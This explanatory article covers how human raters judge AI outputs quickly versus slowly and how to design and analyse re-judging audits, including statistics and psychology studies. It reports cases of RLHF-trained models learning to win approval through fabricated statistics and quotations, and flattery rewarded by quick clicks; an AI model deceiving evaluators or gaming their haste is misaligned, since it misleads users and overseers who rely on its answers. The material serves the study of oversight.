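# Judging the same AI output quickly and slowly: what changed verdicts reveal about human raters

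## Why the same output can get different verdicts

In a re-judging audit, people judge the same AI outputs under two or more sets of conditions, such as quickly and then slowly, and researchers compare the judgments item by item to find out how reliable the quick ones are. Companies and researchers use human judgment to evaluate and train AI systems, and they often get it from people who have a few minutes per item, no reference works and no background in the subject. A rater is a person who judges an output, and a verdict is the judgment the rater records, which may be "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a preference for one of two answers.

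### Who the raters are and where their verdicts go

Some raters are ordinary users. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type in a prompt, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to rank the models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies use such feedback to evaluate, train and advertise their products.

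Other people rate AI outputs for a living. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. Their job titles included search quality rater, AI trainer and LLM evaluator, and they worked for 28 different contractors at a median wage of $15 an hour. Agencies now also recruit coders, lawyers and investment bankers, at higher pay, to grade the outputs of the leading models, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

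Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* describes one such job. The contractor reads a prompt from a real conversation, sums up in a sentence what the user wanted, and compares four answers from ChatGPT. The contractor scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing. Developers can average such scores and preferences over many items to tell whether a new version of a model is better than the old one.

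The same verdicts can also serve as training material in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical reward so that the rewards predict the raters' choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the usual formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal rewards predict an even split of the votes, and a lead of one point predicts about 73% for the leader. Finally, the developers adjust the language model until its answers earn higher rewards, or they have it draft several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Raters never see most of the answers that the reward model scores, so any weakness in their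 verdicts can spread to far more text than they read.

### Time, references and expertise

A judging condition is the combination of time, tools and knowledge a rater has when reaching a verdict. All three can change while the output stays the same.

Time is the easiest factor to vary and the one raters complain about most. Wen and colleagues give one minute as an example of how long an anonymous user may spend on a vote. Paid raters usually get longer, though often less than they want. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checks facts all day with five minutes for each task. Another receives five minutes' pay to review a video that may run three hours. Of the respondents whose employers set an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. The union found its respondents through social media and worker networks, so they may be unhappier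 than the average rater. Still, five minutes looks short compared with the one measurement available. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that people took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, just to rank two long answers to a difficult query.

What a rater can check depends on the tools and references available. One rater may have only the answer on the screen, while another also has the source text, a search engine, or a way to run code. In the programming half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues let raters write test cases and run the program they were judging. A tool can also help without adding information. The interface in *DxHF* (2025) breaks long answers into separate claims and highlights where the answers differ, because people find it hard to compare two long texts and miss things.

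A rater's expertise can also affect the verdict. Android Authority reports that Google used to tell the contractors who rated its Gemini model to skip prompts that required critical expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the company changed the rule in late 2024 and encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood. Under the new rule, a layperson's approval of a technical answer may mean only that the answer was clear and polite. Hiring experts does not solve the problem either, since a biologist with a doctorate told the union that she and her colleagues now do the same tasks as everyone else.

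Verdicts also depend on how much effort raters make, which can confound comparisons between other conditions. International Business Times reports that a contractor who has trained models for several firms admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. More time would not improve those verdicts. Pay can raise or lower effort. Wen and colleagues gave their question-answering raters a reason to be careful by paying $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, while a rater whose pay stops after five minutes has a reason to stop then too. If the slow condition in an audit also pays better, auditors cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of money.

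### One wrong answer under three conditions

Wen and colleagues illustrate the differences with a question about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Option A is that the publications could improve overall, and option B is that publishers would have more money. A language model that the researchers had trained with RLHF chose B, which is wrong. It supported its choice with a long quotation about a 2006 study by two named economists, citing gains of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one, followed by a second study with figures for Australia. Wen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as fabricated. A rater with a three-minute limit and access to the source passage approved the answer, commenting that the statistics showed it to be correct.

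That is the only recorded verdict on this answer. We have to infer how raters would judge it under other conditions, but that is not difficult.

A rater with one minute and no sources can check whether the answer is grammatical, stays on topic and avoids contradicting itself, and it passes all three checks. It also has names, dates, sums of money and quotation marks, which people associate with careful work. Even without sources, the rater could see that the sums are gains to national economies, while option B is about publishers' income, so the figures would not support B if they were all genuine. But noticing this requires checking whether the evidence bears on the option as worded, and someone with sixty seconds and a strong first impression will probably not get that far.

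With thirty minutes, the source passage and a search engine, the rater can look for the quotation in the passage, look up the two studies, and read what the passage says about redirected funds. An invented quotation is fairly easy to expose because the rater can search the passage and find that it isn't there. Selective quotation is harder to catch because the quoted lines are genuine, and the rater has to read the whole text to see what was left out. The question comes from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, say that a typical QuALITY story of about 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Half an hour is therefore plenty of time to search for a quotation, but it leaves little time for other checks if the rater reads the whole story.

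An expert on academic publishing might not need the half hour or the search engine. They would immediately ask where the publishers' extra money is supposed to come from if the funds are only redirected, and they might already know what the cited studies measured. But the task is to say which option the passage supports, and an expert who relies on memory may instead answer with what is true of the field. An expert with one minute can also miss a detail that a patient amateur would find.

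### Speed, accuracy and what a model learns from quick approval

The first two readings reflect the speed-accuracy trade-off, the tendency of faster decisions to be less accurate. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews evidence of it in animals from insects to primates. The usual explanation is that an accurate response requires more information, which takes time to accumulate. People also differ in how they balance speed and accuracy, so neither alone directly measures ability, as *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* stresses. A rater who approves a wrong answer after one minute may be capable of catching the error with more time.

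The explanation also implies that extra time improves a verdict only while the rater can still learn something. Someone who has read an answer twice, with no sources and no knowledge of the subject, will learn little from a third reading. If the only fault is a false date, more time alone may not change the verdict, and access to sources would help more.

Suppose two answers look equally good for the first minute, but one contains an error that takes twenty minutes to find. Raters who stop after a minute will split their votes about evenly. By the formula for the reward model, the two answers then get about equal rewards, so training does not discourage the error. If the wrong answer also has a confident tone and a row of statistics that win over a few more raters, it gets the higher reward, and training favours confidence and statistics. This can happen without the developers intending it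 or the model planning to deceive anyone.

Raters do respond to such features. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier research in which raters judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were and preferred answers that agreed with the user, while models built to mimic human judgments favoured longer answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "fluent wrong answer is preferred" among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval of sources to counter this. Wen and colleagues found that training for approval made wrong answers more convincing to their raters.

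Hurried raters don't cause every bad habit of a trained model, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found no general preference for agreement. In two of them, including the Chatbot Arena votes, raters often favoured the answer that validated the user more, and in the third they often marked it down. The paper also points out that when users are mostly right, raters who prefer agreement are also right, but the reward model may still learn simply to reward agreement. Automatic judges can add their own distortions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models preferred jargon and vague statements more strongly than people did, and language models acting as evaluators preferred sycophantic answers in roughly 75–85% of cases, against about 50% for human raters. Slower and better-informed raters would not correct the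 automatic judges or remove the risk that a reward model learns the wrong lesson from correct verdicts.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that turned out to be excessively flattering. Its training included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a very quick form of verdict. According to OpenAI's account, partly reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

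### Whose verdict counts as the right one

Researchers decide whether a quick verdict is wrong by comparing it with a reference label, the answer they treat as correct, which often comes from slower or better-qualified people. Wen and colleagues define the ideal reward in a similar way. Untimed experts typically establish it, often by pooling their judgments, and it costs too much to use at large scale. In QuALITY, three to five people with no time limit settled the correct choice for each question.

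Two kinds of experiment depend on such a reference. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts. The experts take no part until the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which existing answer keys replaced the experts.

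In debate, two AI systems, or one system in two roles, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors. Debate is a hard test for the judge because one side may have to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it can.

The argument for trusting the slower verdict is that a rater with thirty minutes can do everything a rater with one minute can, and more. Bowman and colleagues accordingly treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. This is a sensible working rule, but it is an assumption and can fail. Slow raters may share a misconception, or spend their extra time absorbing a persuasive argument instead of checking it. They may also become stricter about everything, including good answers.

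The assumption that the second verdict is the true one is weakest where no fact decides the matter. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer a question without holding any opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever cues are at hand. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who started with no view may have a longer justification after ten more minutes but still no settled view, so it would be arbitrary to call the second verdict the true one.

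Researchers can test the assumption that slow verdicts are more accurate when they have an independent check. A computer program passes or fails its tests whatever any rater thinks, so they can score slow and fast verdicts against the same result. Answer keys for reading questions are a less reliable check because they are also the work of careful readers, and checking a new research idea may take months. In every case, some verdicts would change even if the same person judged again under identical conditions, so a single reversal after a longer look is weak evidence that haste caused the first verdict.

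## How to run a re-judging audit and read its numbers

Raters reverse some verdicts by chance, so an auditor needs many pairs of verdicts and a retest control, in which raters judge again under the same condition. Both depend on choices the auditor makes before judging begins.

### Choosing the outputs

An auditor who wants to know whether raters accept more wrong answers when they judge quickly needs three sets of outputs: wrong optimised outputs, wrong ordinary outputs and correct outputs. Developers produce optimised outputs through RLHF or by keeping the highest-scoring draft. The ordinary outputs should answer the same prompts, and ideally come from the same model before RLHF, so that the two sets don't also differ in subject or difficulty.

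An audit needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because without them the auditor can't tell a rater who has become more discerning from one who has started to reject everything. Raters would also soon notice if every answer they saw was wrong.

The reference labels should come from a test, an answer key or people who take no part in the audit. If the labels come from the slow raters' verdicts, the slow verdicts are correct by definition.

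If an audit saves money by re-judging only the outputs that quick raters approved, the approval rate will fall even if extra time has no effect. Some of those approvals happened by chance and won't recur on the second look, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Picking items because hurried people failed them, as the makers of some reading tests do on purpose, exaggerates the gap between hurried and unhurried results for the same reason. So does filtering drafts by the same verdicts that the audit then counts as its fast condition. Auditors can avoid the problem by drawing a random sample of outputs and collecting new fast verdicts on them.

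### The same raters or different ones

If the same people give both verdicts, differences between them, such as how lenient they are, cancel out in the comparison, so fewer raters are needed. But a rater who remembers an answer may repeat the old verdict to look consistent, or may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Either would hide a real effect of the time spent judging.

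Raters' memory of their first verdict matters most when the second follows immediately, as in psychology's two-response design, where people give a quick answer and then a considered one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) also worked this way in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, letting people revise their first answer as they got more time. An auditor can weaken the influence of memory by waiting a few weeks, mixing the old outputs with new ones and not telling raters that any will return.

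The fast verdict has to come first, because a rater who has spent half an hour discovering that a quotation was invented can't forget it. The slow verdict therefore always comes second, and practice or boredom, rather than the extra time, may have changed it.

Having different raters give the fast and slow verdicts on each output solves both problems. The auditor can split the outputs into two halves and randomly assign the raters to two groups. One group judges the first half fast and the second half slowly, and the other group does the reverse. Every output then gets a fast and a slow verdict, every rater works under both conditions, and nobody sees an output twice. However, some flips will now reflect disagreement between two people rather than the difference in time.

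The retest control has to match the main comparison in everything except the change between fast and slow judging. If the same people judge twice, three weeks apart, some should judge fast both times and others slowly both times, with the same three-week gap. If different people give the two verdicts, the control should be two different people judging under the same time limit. This second control will usually show more flips because it includes disagreement between people, so a retest rate borrowed from a study with a different design may be badly off.

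Raters have to know the time limit, but the auditor can keep everything else from them: which model wrote an output, whether that model was trained for approval, how many outputs are wrong, and what the earlier verdict was. The instructions should also avoid implying that the first verdict was a mistake, as "look at this again" does, because raters who look for faults will find them in good answers too.

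Pay is hard to equalise between fast and slow judging. Equal pay per output gives slow raters a reason to rush, while hourly pay earns them more for a slow verdict than a fast one. A reasonable compromise is an hourly rate plus the same bonus for each correct verdict, though bonuses can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In a pilot with paid crowdworkers, Evans and colleagues struggled to find a payment scheme that got people to try hard without looking up answers they were supposed to estimate, and they ran the main study with volunteers.

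### Imposed limits and self-chosen times

Many rating platforms could log how long each verdict takes. Sorting those verdicts into quick and slow ones would be much cheaper than running an experiment, but it wouldn't show how taking more time changes a verdict, because the two groups come from different people and different items.

Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024), in *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, show with a mathematical model how misleading this can be. Each simulated person starts with some initial leaning between two options. Evidence then pushes the person's belief towards the correct option, with a good deal of random noise, and the person decides when the belief reaches a threshold on either side. In a large group, the first people to decide are those who started closest to a threshold. They choose what they already favoured, however good the evidence is.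 The last to decide choose as if they had started with no leaning, and each is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu\theta/D}},$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the evidence, $D$ its noisiness and $\theta$ the distance from neutral to the threshold.

All these people follow the same rule. Those who decide early aren't less accurate because they hurried, and a longer minimum time wouldn't necessarily have helped them, since they had already made up their minds. But Linn and colleagues note that in a group without initial leanings, the people with the best evidence are both the fastest and the most accurate. On a rating platform, raters may quickly and correctly reject an obviously wrong answer but slowly and mistakenly approve a subtly wrong one. The model is theoretical and its sharpest results hold for large groups, but it shows that we can't infer the effect of time from a log of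 how long raters took.

An imposed time limit removes this difficulty because the auditor, not the rater, decides who stops early. The fast limit should leave enough time to read the output but not to check it. If raters can't finish reading, the audit measures guessing. A pilot with the longest outputs shows whether raters can finish within the limit.

Raters in the slow condition may not use the extra time. Evans and colleagues allowed up to several minutes for a slow judgment, but people could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took 30 seconds or less. Forcing people to wait may not help much either. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* compared techniques and found that time pressure made people rely on intuition, but a brief compulsory delay failed to make them reflect. Asking people to justify their decisions worked better, as did offering money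 and training them against common biases. An auditor could therefore ask slow raters for a written reason. Fast raters have no time to write one, so the audit would measure the combined effect of extra time and justification.

It is also useful to add a group with no minimum or maximum time, as *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* did in an experiment on generosity. If the slow and unrestricted groups approve wrong outputs at the same rate and the fast group approves more, the short time limit caused the extra approvals. A company whose raters already choose their own pace would then gain little by slowing them down.

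### Raters who miss the deadline

Some raters will overrun any tight time limit. Dropping them because they never experienced the condition is risky, as a long debate in psychology has shown.

In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people are more generous when they decide quickly. In their game, four players each receive some money and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping everything. Some players had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least ten. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. In the time-pressure group, 65.9% of players missed the limit, while 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early.

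The result depended on whether the analysis included players who answered too late. Among players who kept to the time limits, those under pressure gave 10.37 percentage points more of their money. When all players were included in their randomly assigned groups, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis, the difference was −0.37 points, or practically nothing.

Bouwmeester and colleagues favour an explanation based on which participants were excluded. Earlier studies had found that people who decide slowly tend to give less. Excluding people who miss the deadline removes slow people from the time-pressure group and hardly anyone from the other group, so the time-pressure group looks more generous even if the deadline changed nobody's decision.

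Dropping raters who overrun the short time limit can make haste seem harmful when it has no effect. Suppose half the raters are careful and approve 40% of wrong outputs, the other half are careless and approve 60%, and the time limit affects neither group. Overall, raters approve 50% of wrong outputs in both the fast and slow conditions. If the careful raters all overrun the short limit and the auditor drops their fast verdicts, fast approval rises to 60% while slow approval stays at 50%, so haste seems to raise approval of wrong outputs by 10 percentage points.

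Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, replied that including the latecomers dilutes any real effect, because they ignored the limit. If the limit did nothing to the 65.9% who missed it, the replication's data were still compatible with a true effect of up to 5.45 points among the rest. He also thought the visible countdown, which he had suggested himself, may have affected the results. Players who watched it reach zero could still change their contribution, and they may have become confused, annoyed or unusually reflective. When he adjusted for the personal traits the laboratories had recorded, the difference among punctual players didn't shrink, though it should have if selection on those traits had produced it.

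The point about dilution is sound. The adjustment is weaker evidence because, as Rand says, it covers only recorded traits, and he designed it after seeing the results. He also called the replication ambiguous on whether time pressure has any effect. But dilution only makes an effect look too small, while dropping people can create one where none exists, so the intention-to-treat figure is safer to report first.

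It is better still to design the experiment so that few people are late. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, let players practise with the on-screen slider beforehand and told them that an answer outside the time limit would forfeit any further earnings from the task. Compliance rose to 90.0% under pressure and 92.7% under delay. With the original short instructions, the gap in giving was 7.44 points with everyone included and 7.12 without the latecomers, so excluding them hardly changed the result. High compliance did not settle whether time limits affect giving, however. The gap disappeared with longer, more technical instructions, and *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* also achieved high compliance (93.6% and 88.9%) but found no effect of the time limits in its first study.

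An auditor can copy the practice round and the forfeited bonus. The interface can also record whatever answer the rater has selected when time runs out, so that fewer verdicts are missing. If some still are, the auditor can ask how the missing people would have had to behave to overturn the result. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* had 127 fewer participants under time pressure than under delay, because more of those under pressure had failed the comprehension questions. To cancel its finding, the missing people would have had to give away about 60% of their money, when the average was well below half. In an audit with 20 of 200 fast verdicts missing, the auditor can count all 20 as approvals and then all 20 as rejections. This moves the fast approval rate by ten percentage points, and a conclusion that holds in both cases doesn't depend on the missing verdicts.

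### Counting the changed verdicts

Suppose an auditor has 200 optimised outputs that are wrong, each with one fast and one slow verdict. The numbers are invented but plausible.

| | Approved slow | Rejected slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved fast** | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| **Rejected fast** | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| **Total** | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Since all 200 outputs are wrong, the approval rate is also the false approval rate. It is 55% (110 of 200) in the fast condition and 35% (70 of 200) in the slow one, so the net shift is a fall of 20 points. Between the two conditions, 60 outputs lost their approval and 20 gained it, so 80 of the 200 verdicts changed, a flip rate of 40%. An auditor who reported only the two approval rates would miss half of these changes, because the 20 gains cancel out 20 of the losses.

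McNemar's test shows whether the flips lean in one direction more than chance would explain. It ignores the 120 outputs whose verdict stayed the same. If the change of condition made no difference to the approval rate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and 80 flips should split about 40 to 40. With $b$ flips from approval to rejection and $c$ in the other direction, the statistic is

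$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20} = 20.$$

Researchers conventionally treat a value above 3.84 as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone produces one only 5% of the time. A value of 20 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 audits. A 95% confidence interval for the fall in approval runs from about 12 to 28 points. Both calculations treat the 200 pairs as independent. If five raters had given all the verdicts, one unusual rater could account for much of the pattern, and the auditor would need a method that groups the verdicts by rater.

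McNemar's test concerns the direction of the flips, so the auditor needs the retest control to estimate how many are noise. If 15% of verdicts change when raters judge again under the same condition, subtracting this from the 40% flip rate leaves 25 percentage points attributable to the change of condition.

The subtraction has a precise meaning. Let an output have probability $p$ of approval when judged fast and $s$ when judged slowly. Two independent fast verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, two slow ones with probability $2s(1-s)$, and a fast and a slow one with probability

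$$p(1-s)+s(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)+2s(1-s)\right]+(p-s)^2.$$

So the flip rate between conditions is the average of the two retest rates plus the average squared gap between $p$ and $s$. If the retest rate is 15% in both conditions, the average squared gap is 0.25, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 50 points in an output's chance of approval, far larger than the net shift of 20 points. Because the formula uses both retest rates, the auditor should measure retest flips at both speeds. The formula also assumes that the two verdicts are independent, so it fails if raters remember their first one.

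Retest noise affects the two directions about equally, because repeating the same condition shouldn't change the overall approval rate. A 15% retest rate means about 30 flips, 15 each way. Noise accounts for roughly 15 of the 60 approvals that slow judgment withdrew. It could also account for about 15 of the 20 that slow judgment added, so there is little sign that extra time led raters to accept errors. If the retest group's approval rate drifts, for instance because raters grow stricter with practice, the auditor should also subtract that drift from the net shift.

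Re-judging only approved outputs would save work but mislead the auditor, who would find that 60 of 110 approvals, or 55%, were reversed. The retest control would show that around 15 of those would also have been reversed on a second fast look. The auditor would also miss the 20 rejections that changed to approvals.

### Comparing optimised errors with ordinary ones

A fall from 55% to 35% shows that the raters in this example catch more errors when they have more time. It doesn't show that training for approval contributed to the fall, because people with more time would probably catch more errors in any text. Comparing the fall with the change for the ordinary wrong outputs helps show whether the training mattered.

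| Outputs | Approved fast | Approved slow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, optimised | 55% | 35% | −20 points |
| Wrong, ordinary | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Correct | 85% | 80% | −5 points |

Approval falls by 10 points for ordinary errors and by 20 points for optimised errors. Economists call the 10-point gap between these falls a difference in differences. The fall for ordinary errors estimates how extra time affects approval of wrong answers in general, including any tendency of slow raters to be harsher. The remaining 10 points are associated with optimisation. The approval advantage of optimised errors over ordinary ones therefore shrinks from 15 points when raters hurry to 5 points when they take their time.

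This interpretation assumes that without the training, the optimised outputs would also have lost 10 points. That is more credible if both sets answer the same prompts. It can also matter whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the fast approval rate, since a high rate has further to fall than a low one. In this example the conclusion holds either way, because approval falls by 36% for optimised errors and 25% for ordinary ones under slow judgment.

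Training may also have made the outputs longer, in which case a rater with one minute reads less of each. Length would then partly explain why raters approve the optimised model's outputs when judging quickly. An auditor can check for other causes by comparing outputs of similar length.

The bigger problem is sample size. Suppose the auditor also has 200 ordinary errors, and 50 of their verdicts changed, 35 towards rejection and 15 towards approval. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference between the two sets is then about −1 to 21 points. The audit shows beyond reasonable doubt that extra time matters, but it can't rule out that extra time matters equally for both kinds of error. With 400 outputs in each set and the same proportions, the interval would be about 2 to 18 points. Anyone planning an audit to study optimisation should choose the number of outputs based on this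 comparison.

### Better judgment or only stricter judgment

Slow raters in the example also approve fewer correct outputs, 80% instead of 85%, so they may be more inclined to say no. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers.

The theory imagines that each output makes an impression of some strength on the rater, and that correct outputs make a stronger impression on average than wrong ones. The impressions within each group vary, in the simplest version following two bell curves of equal width. The rater approves everything above a certain cut-off, called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If $H$ is the approval rate for correct outputs and $F$ the approval rate for wrong ones, then

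$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A rater who approves both kinds equally often has a $d'$ of zero.

The fast condition gives $z(0.85) - z(0.55) = 1.04 - 0.13$, or about 0.91. The slow condition gives $z(0.80) - z(0.35) = 0.84 + 0.39$, or about 1.23, so the raters were better at telling correct outputs from optimised errors when they judged slowly.

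Now suppose slow raters had approved only 70% of the correct outputs. Then $d'$ would be $0.52 + 0.39 = 0.91$, the same as before. Optimised errors would still have lost 20 points of approval, McNemar's statistic would still be 20, and the difference in differences would still be 10. Yet the raters would only have raised their threshold for approval, which they could also have done in the fast condition.

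The usual measure of the criterion is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H)+z(F)]$, where zero means no preference for either answer and a negative value means raters lean towards approval. In the original example, $c$ rises from −0.58 to −0.23, so the slow raters became stricter as well as more discerning. In the alternative, it rises from −0.58 to −0.07, but the raters became no more discerning.

The percentage of correct verdicts doesn't show whether raters got better at telling correct outputs from errors or only became stricter. With equal numbers of correct outputs and optimised errors, it rises from 65% to 72.5% in the original example and to 67.5% in the alternative. It rises in the alternative because the fast raters approved too readily, so becoming stricter helped. Calculating $d'$ avoids this problem, but it assumes the two bell curves have equal width. An auditor can test that assumption by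 asking raters how confident they are, which in effect shows their approval rates at several cut-offs.

### When a snap judgment is exploitable

A model in training can exploit a snap judgment if it can raise its approval in ways that wouldn't survive a closer look. An auditor has good evidence of this when three conditions hold together:

1. Raters quickly approve a wrong output.
2. With more time, better tools or more expertise, raters withdraw the approval, and they do so more often than the retest control would predict.
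3. The withdrawal is larger for optimised outputs than for ordinary ones.

Without all three, the results have more ordinary explanations. Quick approval of an error may only mean that the question is hard. Reversals beyond retest noise show that the first verdicts were premature, but if they are just as common for ordinary errors, there is no evidence that training exploited the weakness. The verdicts on correct outputs must also show that the raters haven't merely become stricter.

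In the example, raters approved 110 of the 200 optimised errors when judging quickly and later withdrew 60 of those approvals. Noise alone would explain about 15 of the withdrawals. The extra fall of 10 points fits the third condition, but with 200 outputs in each set its confidence interval includes zero, so the case is likely but not yet proven.

These conditions apply to sets of outputs. A single output with one fast approval and one slow rejection could be one of the 15 chance reversals. The auditor would need several raters at each speed to call that output exploitative.

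The test also misses errors that raters approve in every condition, because it requires someone to withdraw the approval. Raters approved 50 of the optimised errors both times. These may be the most troublesome errors, since a model that learns to produce them gains approval from slow raters as well as fast ones. In the example, they make up a quarter of the wrong outputs and most of the 70 that slow raters approved. The auditor can count them only because the reference labels came from elsewhere. If the people who set the labels also missed an error, the output is counted as correct and every approval of it as good judgment.

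### Auditing without reference labels

Without labels, the auditor can still report the flip rate, the net shift, McNemar's statistic and the retest control, because none of them requires knowing the right answer. Together they show whether and how much verdicts depend on the judging condition.

On factual questions, flips also set a minimum for the number of mistakes. If an answer is judged correct in one condition and incorrect in the other, one of the verdicts must be wrong. A flip rate of 40% therefore means that the error rates of the two conditions add up to at least 40%, for an average of at least 20%. The flip rate doesn't show how the mistakes are divided between the conditions. This minimum doesn't apply to matters of taste, where both verdicts may be sincere.

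Without correctness labels, the auditor can't calculate the false approval rate or $d'$, and so can't tell whether slow raters were more discerning or only stricter. In the example, pooling the 200 optimised errors with 200 correct outputs gives an overall approval rate of 70% for fast judgments and 57.5% for slow ones. In the alternative, where the slow raters gained no discernment, the slow rate is 52.5%, which looks more impressive because approval fell further. Comparing optimised with ordinary outputs has a similar weakness, since a larger fall for optimised outputs may only mean that more of them are wrong.

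Even a partial set of labels helps a good deal. The auditor can plant outputs with known errors among the others, although these errors may be easier to find than the ones a model produces under training. Alternatively, slow raters can state exactly what changed their minds, and a third person can check it. A third person can check a reason like "this quotation isn't in the source", whereas "on reflection it seemed less convincing" gives the auditor no way to choose between the two verdicts.

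## Headlines, repeated statements and altered images judged fast and slow

Psychologists have often compared hurried and unhurried judgments of material with known right answers, such as news headlines, trivia, statistics problems and photographs. Participants weren't rating AI outputs, and much of the material wasn't designed to win their approval. But most of the experiments randomly assigned people to judge quickly or slowly, and in all of them researchers could check both fast and slow judgments against an answer that didn't come from the slow judges. The results help show when haste makes people accept something false and when they would have accepted it anyway.

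### Headlines judged twice

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used the two-response design to find out why people believe false news. The hurried first answer should reflect intuition, and any change in the second shows the effect of further thought. Roughly 600 of their 1,012 online participants answered twice, and the others answered once, with no time limit.

Each person saw 16 headlines from social media. Half were true, and equal numbers favoured each of the two main American parties. They judged whether each headline accurately described something that had happened. They had seven seconds for the first answer, the average time that another group had needed just to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots on a four-by-four grid while they answered. Then they saw the same headline and answered again without the deadline or the dots.

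Remembering the dot pattern made it harder to think during those seven seconds, because it took up some of the mental capacity needed for reasoning. Since the experiment changed time and mental load together, it can't show how much either one mattered.

The researchers wanted to test two theories. The first is that thinking helps people catch their mistakes, so a second look should lower belief in false headlines and leave belief in true ones unchanged. The second is that people think mainly to defend their political side, so a second look should raise belief in headlines that suit their party and lower belief in the rest, whether or not the headlines are true.

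The results fitted the first theory. In their second answers, people accepted fewer false headlines and about as many true ones, so they had become more discerning (a higher $d'$) and not merely stricter. The statistical model's coefficient for the second answer is −0.38, which by the usual reading multiplies the odds of accepting a false headline by $e^{-0.38}$, or about 0.68. If 30% of people accepted a false headline at first, about 23% would accept it on the second look. For true headlines, another coefficient of 0.36 cancels nearly all of this reduction. People found headlines that suited their party more believable, but this preference was equally strong in both answers.

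The experiment had no retest control in which people gave two hurried answers, so reading a headline a second time may by itself have improved their judgment. People who answered only once provide a check because they had also seen each headline just once. People giving hurried first answers believed more false headlines than this group did, whatever their politics, and fewer of the true headlines that went against their party.

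The people who answered only once also help show whether a hasty first answer affects the second. When a headline went against their party, people who had first answered in haste accepted more false headlines and fewer true ones on the second look than people who had never had to hurry. Bago and colleagues found no such effect for headlines that suited people's own party, but they did find one in a preliminary test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines. In that test, the gap in discernment between hurried first answers and unhurried single ones was 0.61 on the model's scale, and a gap of 0.23 remained after the second look, as would be expected if people anchored on their first answers.

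Missed deadlines removed only 4.1% of the first answers from the analysis. The researchers had also planned to drop answers from people who misremembered the dots, but kept them after noticing that people who did worse on the dots also tended to score slightly lower on a reasoning test. Dropping their answers would have left better reasoners in the hurried condition. The analysis that dropped them as planned gave much the same result.

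### Repeated statements under a one-second limit

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the truth effect. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The effect could also influence raters, who may see the same false claim repeatedly when they judge many answers on one subject.

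If ease is a quick cue and recalling facts is slow, people in a hurry should rely more on ease, and the truth effect should grow. Psychologists tested this prediction in three experiments with students at the University of Mannheim, and it failed each time. They randomly assigned the students to hurried or unhurried groups, so different people gave the fast and slow judgments.

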